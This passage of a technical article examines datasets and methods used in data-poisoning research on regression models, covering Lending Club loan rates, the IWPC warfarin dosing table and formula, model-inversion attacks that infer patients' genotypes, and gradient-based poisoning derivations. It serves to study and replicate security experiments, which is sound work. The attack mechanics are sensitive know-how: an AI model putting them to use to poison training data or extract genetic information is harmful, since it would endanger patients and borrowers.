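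*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using only three-year loans made between January 2013 and May 2017. Its outcome data runs to 2020, by which time all of these loans had reached the end of their term. Of the 894,013 loans, 12.24 percent were charged off. In TabularBench's version, which keeps every loan with a final status, the figure is 20 percent. Five-year loans may explain some of the difference, but dropping unfinished loans can also raise the rate.

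A study of interest rates does not have this problem, because every loan has a rate from its first day.

### Rates that changed over time

Lending Club revised its interest rates repeatedly. LendingClub's *Form S-1*, its first registration for the Notes, gave a range of 7.37 to 18.86 percent in 2008. By April 2014 the range was 6.03 to 26.06 percent, and the prospectus containing those figures was an amendment issued to publish a new table of rates. Identical borrowers could therefore get different rates in different years, and no column about the borrower would account for the difference.

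Rescaling hides some of the differences between years. The highest rate of 2008 would be 1 if scaled to that year's range, but it is 0.64 when scaled to the 2014 range. Pooling the years also makes some genuine rows look suspicious. A model that learns mostly from loans made after 2013 may have large errors on older loans that Lending Club priced under different rules, and a defence that removes rows with large errors could remove those loans.

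One way to handle the changes is to separate the loans by date. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* trains its benchmark models on the 94,605 loans made in 2013, which is closer to how a lender works, because lenders have to learn from old loans to judge new ones. The 2018 poisoning study instead drew samples of 5,000 and then 1,400 loans from the whole table, and it does not mention separating them by date. If it did not, its training and test rows cover the same mix of years, and its results are weak evidence of how a poisoned model would perform on next year's loans.

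### A poor fit before any attack

Jagielski and colleagues say that the loan data is not linear, that the clean model's MSE on it is high, and that all their attacks do worse on it than on data that fits a line well. They suggest this is because an attacker can place poisoned rows far from the genuine ones when those lie close to the fitted line, but when the genuine rows are already scattered, poisoned rows stand out less and shift the line less.

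This explanation is plausible, and Lending Club's pricing gives some reason to expect scatter, because rates moved in steps from one sub-grade to the next and the steps changed over the years. But the ratio of rows to columns could produce the same result. The loan table has about 467 training rows and 89 columns, or 5.2 rows per column, against 1.7 for the house table, so the loan model's weights are better determined and harder to shift. The paper lists this ratio among the things that affect an attack, but does not test the two explanations separately. One test would be to train on about 150 loans, which would give the loan table the same ratio as the house table, and see whether the attacks become more effective.

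The high clean MSE also makes attacks look weaker when the paper reports their effects as ratios to that MSE. A small ratio on the loan data may only mean that the model predicted interest rates poorly before the attack, so it is not evidence that the model is secure.

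## The IWPC warfarin dosing data

Warfarin slows blood clotting. Doctors prescribe it to prevent clots and strokes, for example in people with a replacement heart valve or atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that about 2 million Americans started taking it each year.

### How warfarin works and why doses differ

The safe range for a warfarin dose is narrow. Too much can cause uncontrollable bleeding, and too little can allow a life-threatening clot to develop. The right dose is also hard to guess, because one person may need ten times as much as another, according to the Sanger Institute's *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin Dosing?* (2009).

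Doctors check warfarin's effect with the international normalised ratio, or INR. It compares how long a patient's blood takes to clot with the time for a reference sample, so it is about 1 in someone who takes no anticlotting drug. The usual target is 2 to 3. A doctor prescribes a starting dose, tests the patient's blood repeatedly over the following weeks and adjusts the dose until the INR stays in that range. According to NEJM Clinician, only about half of patients on a fixed dose of 5 mg a day are in range.

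Two genes account for much of the difference in dose between patients. The body needs vitamin K to make clotting factors, and it recycles the vitamin with an enzyme encoded by the gene VKORC1. Warfarin blocks this enzyme. Some people have an A instead of a G at one position in their DNA just before the gene. Their cells make less of the enzyme, so a smaller dose is enough to block it. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so the possible genotypes are G/G, A/G and A/A.

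The other gene, CYP2C9, encodes a liver enzyme that breaks down the more potent of warfarin's two forms. Johnson, Caudle and colleagues (2016) review the evidence on its variants in the supplement to a dosing guideline. The \*2 variant works at about half the maximum speed of \*1, the usual variant, and people with two copies of \*3 have almost no enzyme activity. Warfarin stays in their bodies longer, so they need less of it.

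Including the genes improves dose predictions considerably. In *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose of warfarin*, an equation that included them explained 53 to 54 percent of the variation in dose, compared with 17 to 22 percent for one that used only clinical factors.

### The consortium and its 2009 paper

Researchers already knew that both genes affected the dose, but they did not know whether genetic information would improve predictions for patients of every ancestry. To find out, 21 research groups pooled their records as the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium. The groups came from nine countries: Brazil, Israel, Japan, Korea, Singapore, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A later review, *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, gives the totals as 22 groups and 11 countries. Staff at PharmGKB,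 a public database on genes and drug response, curated the combined table of about 5,700 patients.

The number of research groups affects how much poisoning seems realistic. The 59 contributors mentioned earlier are probably individual researchers, but a group is the more natural unit because it keeps and submits its own records. An average group supplied about 270 patients, or 4.8 percent of the dataset. Poisoning 20 percent of it would take about four dishonest groups instead of a dozen dishonest contributors. That is still a lot of collusion, but one compromised group could do more damage than one compromised contributor.

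*Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, analyzes 5,052 of the patients. The consortium fitted its formulas to a derivation cohort of 4,043 patients and tested them on a validation cohort of 1,009, the equivalents of a training set and a test set in machine learning.

The paper compares three ways to choose a dose. The pharmacogenetic formula uses the two genes together with age, height, weight, race and other medicines. The clinical formula leaves out the genes. The fixed-dose rule gives everyone 5 mg a day, or 35 mg a week. Healio's *Pharmacogenetics may improve warfarin dosing in outliers* (2009) reports these results:

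| Rule | Mean absolute error (mg a week) | Low-dose patients overestimated | High-dose patients underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacogenetic formula | 8.5 | 59.7% | 66.7% |
| Clinical formula | 9.9 | 74.8% | 86.2% |
| Fixed dose | 13.0 | 100% | 100% |

Low-dose patients needed 21 mg of warfarin a week or less, and high-dose patients needed 49 mg or more. Together, the two groups made up 46 percent of the patients.

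The consortium also counted how often each rule came within 20 percent of a patient's actual dose. A fixed 35 mg dose is that close only for patients who need about 29 to 44 mg, so it missed for every low-dose and high-dose patient. The pharmacogenetic formula did significantly better than both alternatives in those two groups. For patients in between, the three rules did about equally well.

The paper's abstract reports that the pharmacogenetic formula "accurately identified" 49.4 percent of low-dose patients in the validation cohort, compared with 33.3 percent for the clinical formula. For high-dose patients, the figures were 24.8 and 7.2 percent. These percentages probably count patients whom each formula put in the correct dose group, whether or not the predicted dose was within 20 percent of the true dose. If Healio's overestimates are errors of more than 20 percent, the 59.7 percent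 in the table leaves at most 40.3 percent of low-dose patients within that margin, which is less than the abstract's 49.4 percent.

*Extending and evaluating a warfarin dosing algorithm*, by Sagrieya, Berube and colleagues, tested the formula on 108 other people on long-term warfarin. It came within 1 mg a day of the actual dose for 63 percent of them, compared with 54 percent for the clinical formula and 38 percent for a fixed dose. The ranking is the same as in the 2009 paper, although the sample is small.

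A model trained on this table therefore makes large errors even without poisoning. The pharmacogenetic formula is off by an average of 1.2 mg a day, and it tends to predict doses too close to the average for patients who need unusually high or low ones.

### The dosing formula

The consortium fitted the formula by ordinary least squares, but it predicts the square root of the weekly dose instead of the dose itself. Johnson and colleagues print all the coefficients:

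$$\sqrt{\text{dose}} = 5.6044 - 0.2614A + 0.0087H + 0.0128W + \text{adjustments}$$

Here $A$ is age in decades, $H$ is height in centimetres, $W$ is weight in kilograms and the dose is in milligrams a week. The adjustments are:

| Factor | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| VKORC1 | A/G −0.8677; A/A −1.6974; unknown −0.4854 |
| CYP2C9 | \*1/\*2 −0.5211; \*1/\*3 −0.9357; \*2/\*2 −1.0616; \*2/\*3 −1.9206; \*3/\*3 −2.3312; unknown −0.2188 |
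| Race | Asian −0.1092; Black or African American −0.2760; missing or mixed −0.1032 |
| Other medicines | Enzyme inducer +1.1816; amiodarone −0.5503 |

A white patient with the genotypes G/G and \*1/\*1 who takes neither enzyme inducers nor amiodarone has no adjustments. Enzyme inducers make the liver break warfarin down faster, so the patient needs more. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, slows the breakdown, so the patient needs less.

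Take a white patient aged 60 who is 170 cm tall, weighs 80 kg, takes no other medicines and has the genotypes A/G and \*1/\*1:

$$5.6044 - 0.2614(6) + 0.0087(170) + 0.0128(80) - 0.8677 = 5.6713$$

Squaring 5.6713 gives 32.2 mg a week, or about 4.6 mg a day. The same person with other genotypes would get very different weekly doses:

| VKORC1 | CYP2C9 \*1/\*1 | CYP2C9 \*1/\*3 | CYP2C9 \*3/\*3 |
|---|---|---|---|
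| G/G | 42.8 mg | 31.4 mg | 17.7 mg |
| A/G | 32.2 mg | 22.4 mg | 11.2 mg |
| A/A | 23.4 mg | 15.3 mg | 6.3 mg |

The genes alone change this person's dose almost sevenfold.

Because the published model predicts the square root of the dose, the size of an adjustment in milligrams varies between patients. Amiodarone lowers the weekly dose by 5.9 mg for the patient in the example, but by only 2.5 mg if the same patient has the A/A and \*3/\*3 genotypes. The weights of a model that predicts the dose directly therefore cannot be compared with the published coefficients.

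Squaring could also hide the effects of an attack. A badly poisoned model might predict an impossible value of −6 for the square root of the dose, which would become an ordinary-looking 36 mg when squared. In attacks on the consortium's version of the model, checking the predictions before squaring them would reveal such errors.

### Missing values, ancestry and differences between sites

The formula requires height and weight, but some patients' records lack them. Analysts of warfarin data have used regression to predict missing heights from weight, race and sex, and missing weights from height, race and sex. The predicted values lack the scatter of real measurements, so these rows look more regular than rows with measured values.

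If a genotype is missing, the formula has an adjustment for "unknown", which treats the patient as a rough average of the known genotypes. An analyst can sometimes infer a missing VKORC1 genotype instead, because the consortium's sites tested up to seven positions that people tend to inherit together, so a result at one position is good evidence about the others.

The simplest way to handle missing genotypes is to drop the patients who lack them. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) removed everyone without both genotypes and kept the consortium's division into two cohorts. This left 2,644 training patients and 853 validation patients, 31 percent fewer in total than the consortium had analysed. The training cohort lost 35 percent of its patients and the validation cohort only 15 percent. A random division would have given nearly equal losses, so either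 the missing genotypes were unevenly spread between the cohorts or some other filter also removed patients. If whole sites failed to test for a variant, dropping incomplete rows would remove particular countries and hospitals instead of a random sample of patients.

The dataset also represents ancestry poorly. None of the nine countries is in Africa, and the race column records what the patient reported or the local investigator decided. The genetic columns predict dose better for some patients than for others. According to Johnson and colleagues, variants in VKORC1, CYP2C9 and a third gene, CYP4F2, explain about 35 percent of the variation in dose among white patients but only about 10 percent among African Americans.

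One reason is that the table distinguishes only the \*1, \*2 and \*3 variants of CYP2C9. Four others (\*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11) also reduce the dose a patient needs, and they are most common in people of African ancestry. A test that looks only for \*2 and \*3 usually reports these variants as \*1, and the formula then recommends too much warfarin. Those errors might lead a defence such as TRIM to remove genuine records of Black patients more often than those of white patients. An experimenter can check this by counting the discarded records by race.

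The sites also differed in what they recorded. *A Genome-Wide Association Study Confirms VKORC1, CYP2C9, and CYP4F2 as Principal Genetic Determinants* describes one local protocol, used for 1,053 Swedish patients. The researchers did not collect body weight, and they defined a patient's dose as the average over at least three consecutive INR readings between 2 and 3. Another clinic could reasonably use a different rule and record a different dose for the same patient.

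Even a carefully recorded dose is just the one at which a doctor stopped adjusting. Several doses might keep a patient's INR between 2 and 3, and the doctor has no reason to try the others once one works. Some patients also skip pills, so the prescribed dose may not be what they took. Some of a model's error on this dataset therefore comes from the doctor's choice among several safe doses, and adding more patient variables would not remove it.

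Patients who never reached a stable dose have no target value to predict, so the table probably underrepresents the hardest cases. The table also includes the INR that each patient reached on the stable dose. Nobody could know that value when choosing a starting dose, so using it as a predictor is leakage, as with the repayment columns in the loan table.

### Later trials and current guidance

The 2009 paper measured how close the formula's doses were to the doses that doctors had already found. It did not test whether patients did better when doctors used the formula, and later randomised trials gave mixed results.

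*Warfarin pharmacogenomics* (Kimmel, 2015) reviews the two larger warfarin trials. The American trial, COAG, compared dosing with and without genetic information during the first five days of treatment, and found that using genetic information brought no benefit on its main outcome. The British part of a European trial, EU-PACT, compared a genetic formula with a relatively fixed starting dose and had a more favourable result. *A systematic analysis and comparison of warfarin initiation strategies* (French, Wang and colleagues) points to this difference in the comparison groups and notes that EU-PACT began with larger loading doses.

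The choice of comparison seems a plausible explanation, given the prediction errors reported in the 2009 paper. The pharmacogenetic formula's error was only 1.4 mg a week smaller than the clinical formula's but 4.5 mg a week smaller than the fixed dose's, so a trial against fixed dosing was more likely to find a benefit.

The current guideline comes from the Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC), a separate body that advises doctors on genetic test results. CPIC lists its December 2016 update as the latest version and reports no changes to the dosing recommendations since then. According to the abstract of *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guideline for Pharmacogenetics-Guided Warfarin Dosing* (2017), the guideline explains how to use a patient's genotype if it is already known, and its recommendations differ by ancestry.

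The formula is therefore a real clinical tool, but it only suggests a starting dose, which doctors then check with blood tests. Doctors can also prescribe newer drugs instead of warfarin, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which do not need INR monitoring and which these two genes are not known to affect. Johnson and colleagues expected reliance on warfarin to fall as those drugs spread, but expected it to remain widely used around the world.

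### Where to get the file

PharmGKB made the patient table public for research, without names or other identifying details, and Fredrikson and colleagues used that version. The consortium's old website is now an archive. Its front page, PharmGKB's *PGx Consortia*, has no download link for the table but lists feedback@pharmgkb.org as the contact for past contributors who need data. Other researchers can reasonably try the same address.

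As with the loans, the 2018 team's processed file is the best source for repeating their experiment, because starting from the original data would require new decisions about missing values. Anyone who wants to study those decisions, or to separate patients by site, needs the original data.

### How the table entered security research

Fredrikson and colleagues brought the warfarin data to a security audience in a 2014 USENIX Security paper on privacy rather than poisoning. Hospitals often keep patient records secret but publish formulas derived from those records, so the team asked whether a published formula could reveal a patient's genes. Because the consortium's table was public, it was a convenient substitute for secret records.

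Their attack, called model inversion, runs the dosing model backwards. The attacker knows the model, a patient's stable dose $y$ and some background such as age, race, height and weight. He lists every possible patient $x$ who matches the known facts, calculates the dose $f(x)$ that the model would predict for each, and gives every candidate genotype $g$ a score:

$$\text{score}(g) = \sum_{x \text{ with genotype } g} \pi\big(y, f(x)\big)\prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

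The term $\pi(y, f(x))$ is the probability that a patient's real dose is $y$ when the model predicts $f(x)$. The product multiplies the frequencies of each of the patient's attributes. The attacker chooses the genotype with the highest score.

Suppose the 60-year-old from the earlier example has a stable dose of 23 mg a week, and the attacker knows everything except the genotypes. Two combinations in the dose table fit well: A/A with \*1/\*1, at 23.4 mg, and A/G with \*1/\*3, at 22.4 mg. About three quarters of patients have the CYP2C9 genotype \*1/\*1, so the first combination is more likely and the attacker guesses A/A.

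The attack identified the VKORC1 genotype correctly for up to 58 percent of patients, compared with 36 percent for always guessing the most common one. For CYP2C9 it was no more accurate than always guessing \*1/\*1. A model trained specifically to predict CYP2C9 did no better, so the failure is probably due more to the data than to the attack.

The team then tested differential privacy, a standard protection that adds random noise during training so that including or removing one patient changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more noise. At $\varepsilon = 1$ or below, the noise largely prevented the attack on linear regression.

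To find out how much the noise would harm patients, the researchers simulated a 90-day clinical trial with patients from the validation cohort. One group started on a fixed 10 mg a day. The other two started on twice their predicted dose, with an ordinary model making the predictions for one group and a differentially private model for the other. After two days, simulated clinics began adjusting each dose according to the patient's INR. The researchers used a mathematical model of the body to convert doses into INR values, and published risk figures to convert those into probabilities of stroke, bleeding and death.

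With $\varepsilon$ at 5 or below, the private models were worse for patients than the fixed dose, with a risk of death up to 1.26 times as high. At 20 or above, they reduced some risks but gave little privacy. No tested setting both protected the genotypes and kept patients as safe as fixed dosing did.

The figure of 1.26 depends on simulated patients and on risk estimates from other studies, so it is weak evidence of how many real patients would die. But the simulation suggests that a bad starting dose can harm patients even when clinics test their blood and adjust the dose. The errors in that experiment came from random noise rather than from an attacker who chose them, but the same simulation would work with a poisoned model in place of the private one.

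Jagielski and colleagues used the table in their 2018 poisoning study and cited this paper for their method of selecting patients. They measured how much their attacks changed the predicted doses, but not how those doses would affect patients.

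## Preparing the tables for an attack experiment

Jagielski and colleagues prepared the three tables in much the same way before attacking them. They selected rows, encoded categories as numbers, rescaled every value to between 0 and 1, and split each table into thirds. Their paper describes these steps briefly and doesn't fully specify several of them, including some that can change an attack's score considerably.

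### From raw table to training rows

The team kept only warfarin patients with an INR between 2 and 3. A patient outside that range was probably on the wrong dose, so the filter removes unreliable target doses. It also applies to the test rows, so the scores cover only patients whose treatment was working. The team drew a sample of 5,000 loans because the full table, with 887,383, was so large.

The researchers then cut each table to 1,400 rows so that all three would be the same size. They list the house table at 1,400 rows but report 1,460 houses elsewhere in the paper, so they may have rounded the number or dropped 60 houses. The cut keeps 96 percent of the houses, about a quarter of the warfarin patients and 0.16 percent of the loans. A second team that draws its own sample will therefore get nearly the same houses but almost entirely different loans.

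The paper gives no rule for blank cells. When a categorical variable is blank, the experimenter can either treat "none" as a separate value or put a 0 in every column for that variable, which is the default in the usual encoding function of pandas, a Python data library. Ordinary least squares makes the same predictions either way, but ridge and LASSO may not, because they penalize the weight on the extra "none" column. The second method also leaves some genuine rows with no 1 in a variable's columns, so a defence that requires exactly one would reject every house without alley access.

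Experimenters must fill in missing numeric values, usually with the column's average. If they compute that average after adding the poisoned rows, those rows also change the values filled into the genuine rows.

The next step is one-hot encoding, which requires deciding which columns are categories. The house table records the type of dwelling with codes such as 20 and 60, which software will treat as quantities unless the column is marked as categorical. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) handles this problem in one of its datasets by removing every numeric column with ten or fewer distinct values. That rule would be a mistake on the house table because it would also delete real counts, such as bedrooms and fireplaces.

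Rescaling maps a column's smallest value $l$ to 0 and its largest value $u$ to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x-l}{u-l}$$

Jagielski and colleagues state this formula only for a fourth dataset, of malicious PDF files, but they presumably used it on the three tables too.

Last, the team splits the rows into thirds and averages the results over five runs. It calls this "the standard cross-validation method", though in ordinary cross-validation every row is held out once. If each run draws a new random split of the same 1,400 rows, any two training sets share about a third of their rows, and about 13 percent of the rows never appear in a training set. The five results are therefore not independent, and their spread understates how much the score would vary on fresh data.

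### What the released files can settle

The scripts and processed tables in Jagielski's *manip-ml* are the best evidence of what the team ran. Later work with these files gives some reason to check them against the paper.

In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) split the released house and warfarin files into 300 training, 250 validation and 500 test rows, following an earlier study by Şuvak and colleagues. This gives a total of 1,050 rows rather than 1,400. The 2018 paper also trains on 300 rows in one appendix, which repeats an older attack on the PDF data. The released scripts may therefore default to 300 training rows, so it helps to print the sizes of the three parts before comparing a result with the paper's.

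The column counts for the house data are also hard to reconcile. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues count 3 numerical and 38 categorical features in the processed warfarin file. The categorical features would need an average of 4.3 values each to produce the 167 columns in the 2018 paper, which is plausible. In the house file they count 35 numerical and 19 categorical features. Those 19 would need an average of 12.6 values each to produce 275 columns, and few columns in the Ames data have that many. Either the released file has fewer columns than the paper reports, or the later team grouped or dropped some. Counting the columns in the file's header row would show which.

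### Rows per column

Encoding changes the three tables by very different amounts:

| Table | Columns before | Columns after | Rows per column, 467 training rows | Rows per column, 300 training rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 81 | 275 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Warfarin | 67 | 167 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Loan | 75 | 89 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

A model with few rows per column is easier to move because each weight depends on only a few records. For ordinary least squares and a single poisoned row $(x_c, y_c)$, the effect has an exact formula. If $f$ is the clean model, the poisoned row raises the MSE over the $n$ clean training rows by

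$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{h}{(1+h)^2}\,\big(y_c-f(x_c)\big)^2, \qquad h = \tilde{x}_c^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}\tilde{x}_c$$

Here $X$ contains the features of the clean training rows plus a column of 1s for the constant, and $\tilde{x}_c$ contains the poisoned row's features and the same extra 1. The number $h$ is the poisoned row's leverage, which is large when few clean rows resemble it. In the six-point example from the first section, the poisoned row at (1, 0) has a leverage of 0.6 and lies 1 away from the clean line. With $n$ = 5, the formula gives 0.047, the same increase as before.

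The average leverage of the training rows equals the number of fitted weights divided by the number of rows, which is roughly the inverse of rows per column. It is about 0.59 for the house table, 0.36 for warfarin and 0.19 for loans. If a poisoned row copies the features of a training row with average leverage, and its response is equally far from the clean prediction in each table, it does about 1.7 times as much damage on the house table as on the loan table, only because the tables have different shapes.

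This calculation covers one poisoned row, not the combined effect of dozens, and it measures damage only on the training rows. Having few rows per column also raises the clean model's error on new data, so a reported ratio of poisoned to clean MSE could rise or fall.

The results from Guedes-Ayala and colleagues suggest that having few rows per column is less of a problem for a well-tuned ridge model. They attacked versions of the house table with 5, 10 and all 19 of the categorical features. At their highest poisoning level, the MSE under an older benchmark attack was 0.0268, 0.0269 and 0.0270 respectively, so adding columns made almost no difference. This may be because the ridge penalty holds down the weights of rare categories and the attack altered only numerical features. The number of rows per column probably matters most for ordinary least squares and models with a weak penalty.

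Training on about 150 loans, as in the test suggested earlier, would give the loan table the same ratio as the house table. The warfarin table would need about 284 patients to match that ratio.

### How many rows "20 percent" means

In their attack experiments, Jagielski and colleagues vary the poisoning rate, the attacker's share of all the training rows, from 4 to 20 percent in steps of 4. For 467 clean training rows, the last column below gives the numbers of poisoned rows that this implies. The middle column gives the numbers for a team that mistakes the percentages for ratios:

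| Stated amount | As a ratio, $p/n$ | As a rate, $p/(n+p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 19 | 19 |
| 8% | 37 | 41 |
| 12% | 56 | 64 |
| 16% | 75 | 89 |
| 20% | 93 | 117 |

Confusing a poisoning rate with a poisoning ratio makes little difference at 4 percent, but at 20 percent a rate gives the attacker a quarter more rows. Papers don't always use "poisoning rate" in the same way. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use it for a percentage of the training rows, which is a ratio. Their 20 percent adds 60 poisoned rows to 300 clean ones, whereas a true rate of 20 percent would add 75, because a rate counts the poisoned rows in the total.

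### Rescaling before or after the poison

In the 2018 set-up, the attacker must choose values between 0 and 1 after the data have been rescaled. No poisoned house can cost more than the most expensive genuine one, so the poison cannot change the scale.

If the experimenter adds poison in dollars and rescales afterwards, one row can change the scale for all the others. Suppose a poisoned row has a price of $7,550,000, which is the highest genuine price with an extra zero. After rescaling, every genuine price falls between 0 and 0.096. The squared error for a prediction that is off by $72,010 falls from 0.01 to about 0.00009, so the model appears about a hundred times better than it is when measured by MSE.

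This mistake is easy to spot because the MSE falls sharply when the poison is added. A direct check is to confirm that the smallest and largest clean responses are still 0 and 1 after rescaling.

An extreme value in a feature can instead leave that column with almost no effect on predictions. If a poisoned row makes the column's range ten times as wide, the weight must be ten times as large for the genuine values to have the same effect, and ridge penalizes that weight a hundred times as much. Dividing the column's weight by its range gives the effect of one original unit, such as a square foot. If the column has lost its influence, this effect will be much smaller than in the clean model.

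A deployed system cannot rescale its data before the poison arrives, because it cannot identify the poisoned rows. It can set fixed limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and reject anything outside them. An experiment that rescales the data before adding poison is a fair test of a system with such limits, but it probably makes a system without them look more robust than it is.

The scaling limits can come from the whole clean table or from the training rows alone. Using the whole table lets the test rows influence the preparation slightly. Using only the training rows avoids this, but then some test values fall outside 0 to 1. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* rescales test rows with the training limits and clips their features to that range. Clipping the true responses in a regression task the same way would be wrong, because it would hide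 errors on the most expensive houses. Training-only limits can also change between runs. Each training set holds a third of the rows, so it has a two-in-three chance of leaving out the most expensive house, and the five runs could each measure MSE on a different dollar scale. The simplest solution is to convert every error to dollars before averaging.

### Choosing the penalty on clean or poisoned data

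Jagielski and colleagues set the penalty strength $\lambda$ by cross-validation but don't say whether the data for this step included poisoned rows. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues set $\lambda$ by ten-fold cross-validation on unpoisoned rows.

*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) compares ways of setting the regularization penalty. Attacks were very effective when the penalty was very small or had been tuned on clean data. A very large penalty made the model more robust but less accurate without an attack. When the penalty was learned with the poison present, it increased with the share of poison, and without an attack the model was as accurate as the one tuned on clean data. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), a longer study of the same question, also found that the learned penalty increases with the number of poisoned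 rows.

Tuning on clean data tends to make attacks look stronger. It is also unrealistic, since a victim with a dataset known to be clean could train on that instead. But with ordinary cross-validation on poisoned data, the held-out rows include poison, so model selection partly favors models that predict the poison well.

A stronger penalty does not always help, either. In the six-point example, the MSE on the clean points after poisoning is 0.047 for ordinary least squares and 0.079 for ridge with $\lambda$ = 0.25. Ridge does worse because there is only one feature and the clean points lie exactly on a line, so the penalty has no overfitting to correct and only flattens the slope further.

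The size of the penalty can also affect comparisons between attacks. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues tried five values from 0.001 to 10 on the house table and found that the gap between their attack and the older one shrank as the penalty grew. Two attacks could therefore look equally good in a study only because its penalty was large.

Listing the chosen $\lambda$ at every poisoning level exposes most mistakes. If $\lambda$ never changes, the experimenter probably tuned it once on clean data. If the curve of poisoned MSE does not equal the clean model's MSE at zero poison, the two models probably had different penalties. If a LASSO model's MSE is close to the variance of the responses, the penalty may have removed every feature, leaving a model that predicts the average for every record. For the rescaled house prices in Kaggle's training file, that variance is about 0.012.

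### Splitting at random or by date

Splitting the loans by date is closer to real use than splitting them at random, because lenders use data on past loans to price new ones. The same applies to house sales. The warfarin table divides more naturally by research group, which would test whether a model still works at a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

Splitting by date usually raises the clean error, because prices and lending rules change over time. This can make an attack look weaker. Suppose a random split gives a clean MSE of 0.01 and a poisoned MSE of 0.03, and splitting by date adds 0.01 to both. The attack still raises the MSE by 0.02, but the ratio of poisoned to clean MSE falls from 3 to 2.

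If an experimenter splits the data randomly when the application calls for a split by date, the validation and test errors will agree, but both will be too low. The problem shows up only when someone tests the clean model on a later year that was left out of training.

A loan file assembled from quarterly downloads is likely to be in date order, so cutting it into consecutive thirds without shuffling will probably split it by date. The test error is then likely to exceed the validation error. All five runs also use the same split, so a deterministic attack gives the same score five times.

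Splitting by date can also put rescaled test values outside the training range. If the training houses sold from 2006 to 2008, a sale in 2010 has a rescaled year of 2, twice the largest value in the training data. A large weight on the year column then produces large errors on every recent sale, whether or not poison caused the weight.

### What a study has to report

To repeat an experiment, another team first needs the exact input data. The dataset's name isn't enough to identify it, because the loan table exists in many versions. The study should publish the processed file or its checksum, the rule for handling missing values, the list of columns after encoding, and the row numbers in each split. If the file comes from *manip-ml*, the study should also give the commit identifier, because the repository has seven commits and no numbered releases.

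For the poison, a formula is clearer than a percentage. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* defines its number of poisoned rows as

$$q = \max\{1, \lfloor \rho n \rfloor\}$$

where $\rho$ is the stated percentage, $n$ is the number of training rows and the brackets mean rounding down. This settles both the definition and the rounding, and for 467 rows and 20 percent it gives 93. Publishing the poisoned rows themselves would be better still, since other teams could then test a defence on them without rerunning the attack.

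The attack's settings also matter. Jagielski and colleagues tried seven step sizes for their gradient search at 20 percent poison, kept the one that did the most damage, and stopped when an iteration changed the attacker's objective by less than 0.00001. Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.LinRegGDPoisoner*, a public implementation of a gradient attack on regression, has a default tolerance of 0.001 and a maximum of 15 iterations. If the tolerance works the same way, this search can stop much earlier, which might make a defence look stronger than it is.

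The results should include the clean and poisoned MSE separately, the score from every run, and the range in dollars, percentage points or milligrams that the 0 to 1 scale represents. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report a normalised error, the test MSE divided by the mean squared response in the test rows. This is easier to interpret because a model that predicts 0 for everything scores 1. The division removes the effect of the unit's size but not the effect of where zero is set, so researchers who use this measure still have to state whether 0 represents a house price of $0 or $34,900.

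## Running the poisoning attacks and what they achieved

The attacker faces the two-level problem described in the first section. He picks the rows that do the most damage to predictions on clean data after the learner has fitted its model to all the rows. Nobody can solve this exactly for tables of realistic size. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues tried their version in Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which found the best attack only for toy problems with one poisoned row and at most two features of each type. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* reports similar difficulty for logistic regression, which predicts classes. Each published attack is therefore the best that a particular search found, and a better search might find a more damaging one.

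### How the gradient passes through the fitted weights

Jagielski and colleagues use a gradient search, which improves a starting set of poisoned rows one at a time. For each row, it calculates the direction that would raise the error fastest, takes a step that way, moves any value outside the range 0 to 1 back to the nearest boundary, and refits the model. If a step makes no progress, the step size shrinks by a quarter.

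The hard part is calculating the direction, because the poisoned row $x_c$ affects the clean error $W$ only through the fitted weights $\theta$. The attacker therefore needs to know how the weights would change if he moved the row slightly.

Training ends at weights where the derivative of the training loss $L$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Moving the poisoned row makes that derivative slightly different from zero, and the weights have to shift until it is zero again. Solving for that shift and applying the chain rule gives the gradient:

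$$\nabla_{x_c} W = -\,\big(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta L\big)\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta W$$

The factor $\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta L$ measures how much the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights changes when the poisoned row moves. The inverse of the curvature, $(\nabla^2_\theta L)^{-1}$, converts that change into a change in the weights, and $\nabla_\theta W$ converts the change in the weights into a change in the clean error. When only a few rows determine a weight, the curvature is small and its inverse is large, so a small move of the poisoned row changes that weight a lot.

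For example, if a poisoned point at (0.75, 0.25) is added to the five clean points on the line $y = x$ from the first section, ordinary least squares fits the line $y = 0.846x$. Raising the poisoned response by 0.01 would raise the slope by about 0.0031, and raising the slope by 0.01 lowers the clean MSE by about 0.00115. The product of the two rates is −0.036, so the attacker should lower the response. The same calculation for the feature gives +0.048, so the attacker should also move the point to the right. Repeating these steps moves the point to (1, 0), the most damaging position in the square.

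LASSO's penalty has no curvature, so Jagielski and colleagues use the same curvature matrix for LASSO as for ordinary least squares. The gradient therefore doesn't account for cases where a small change to a poisoning point would make LASSO add or drop a feature.

### The choices behind each attack

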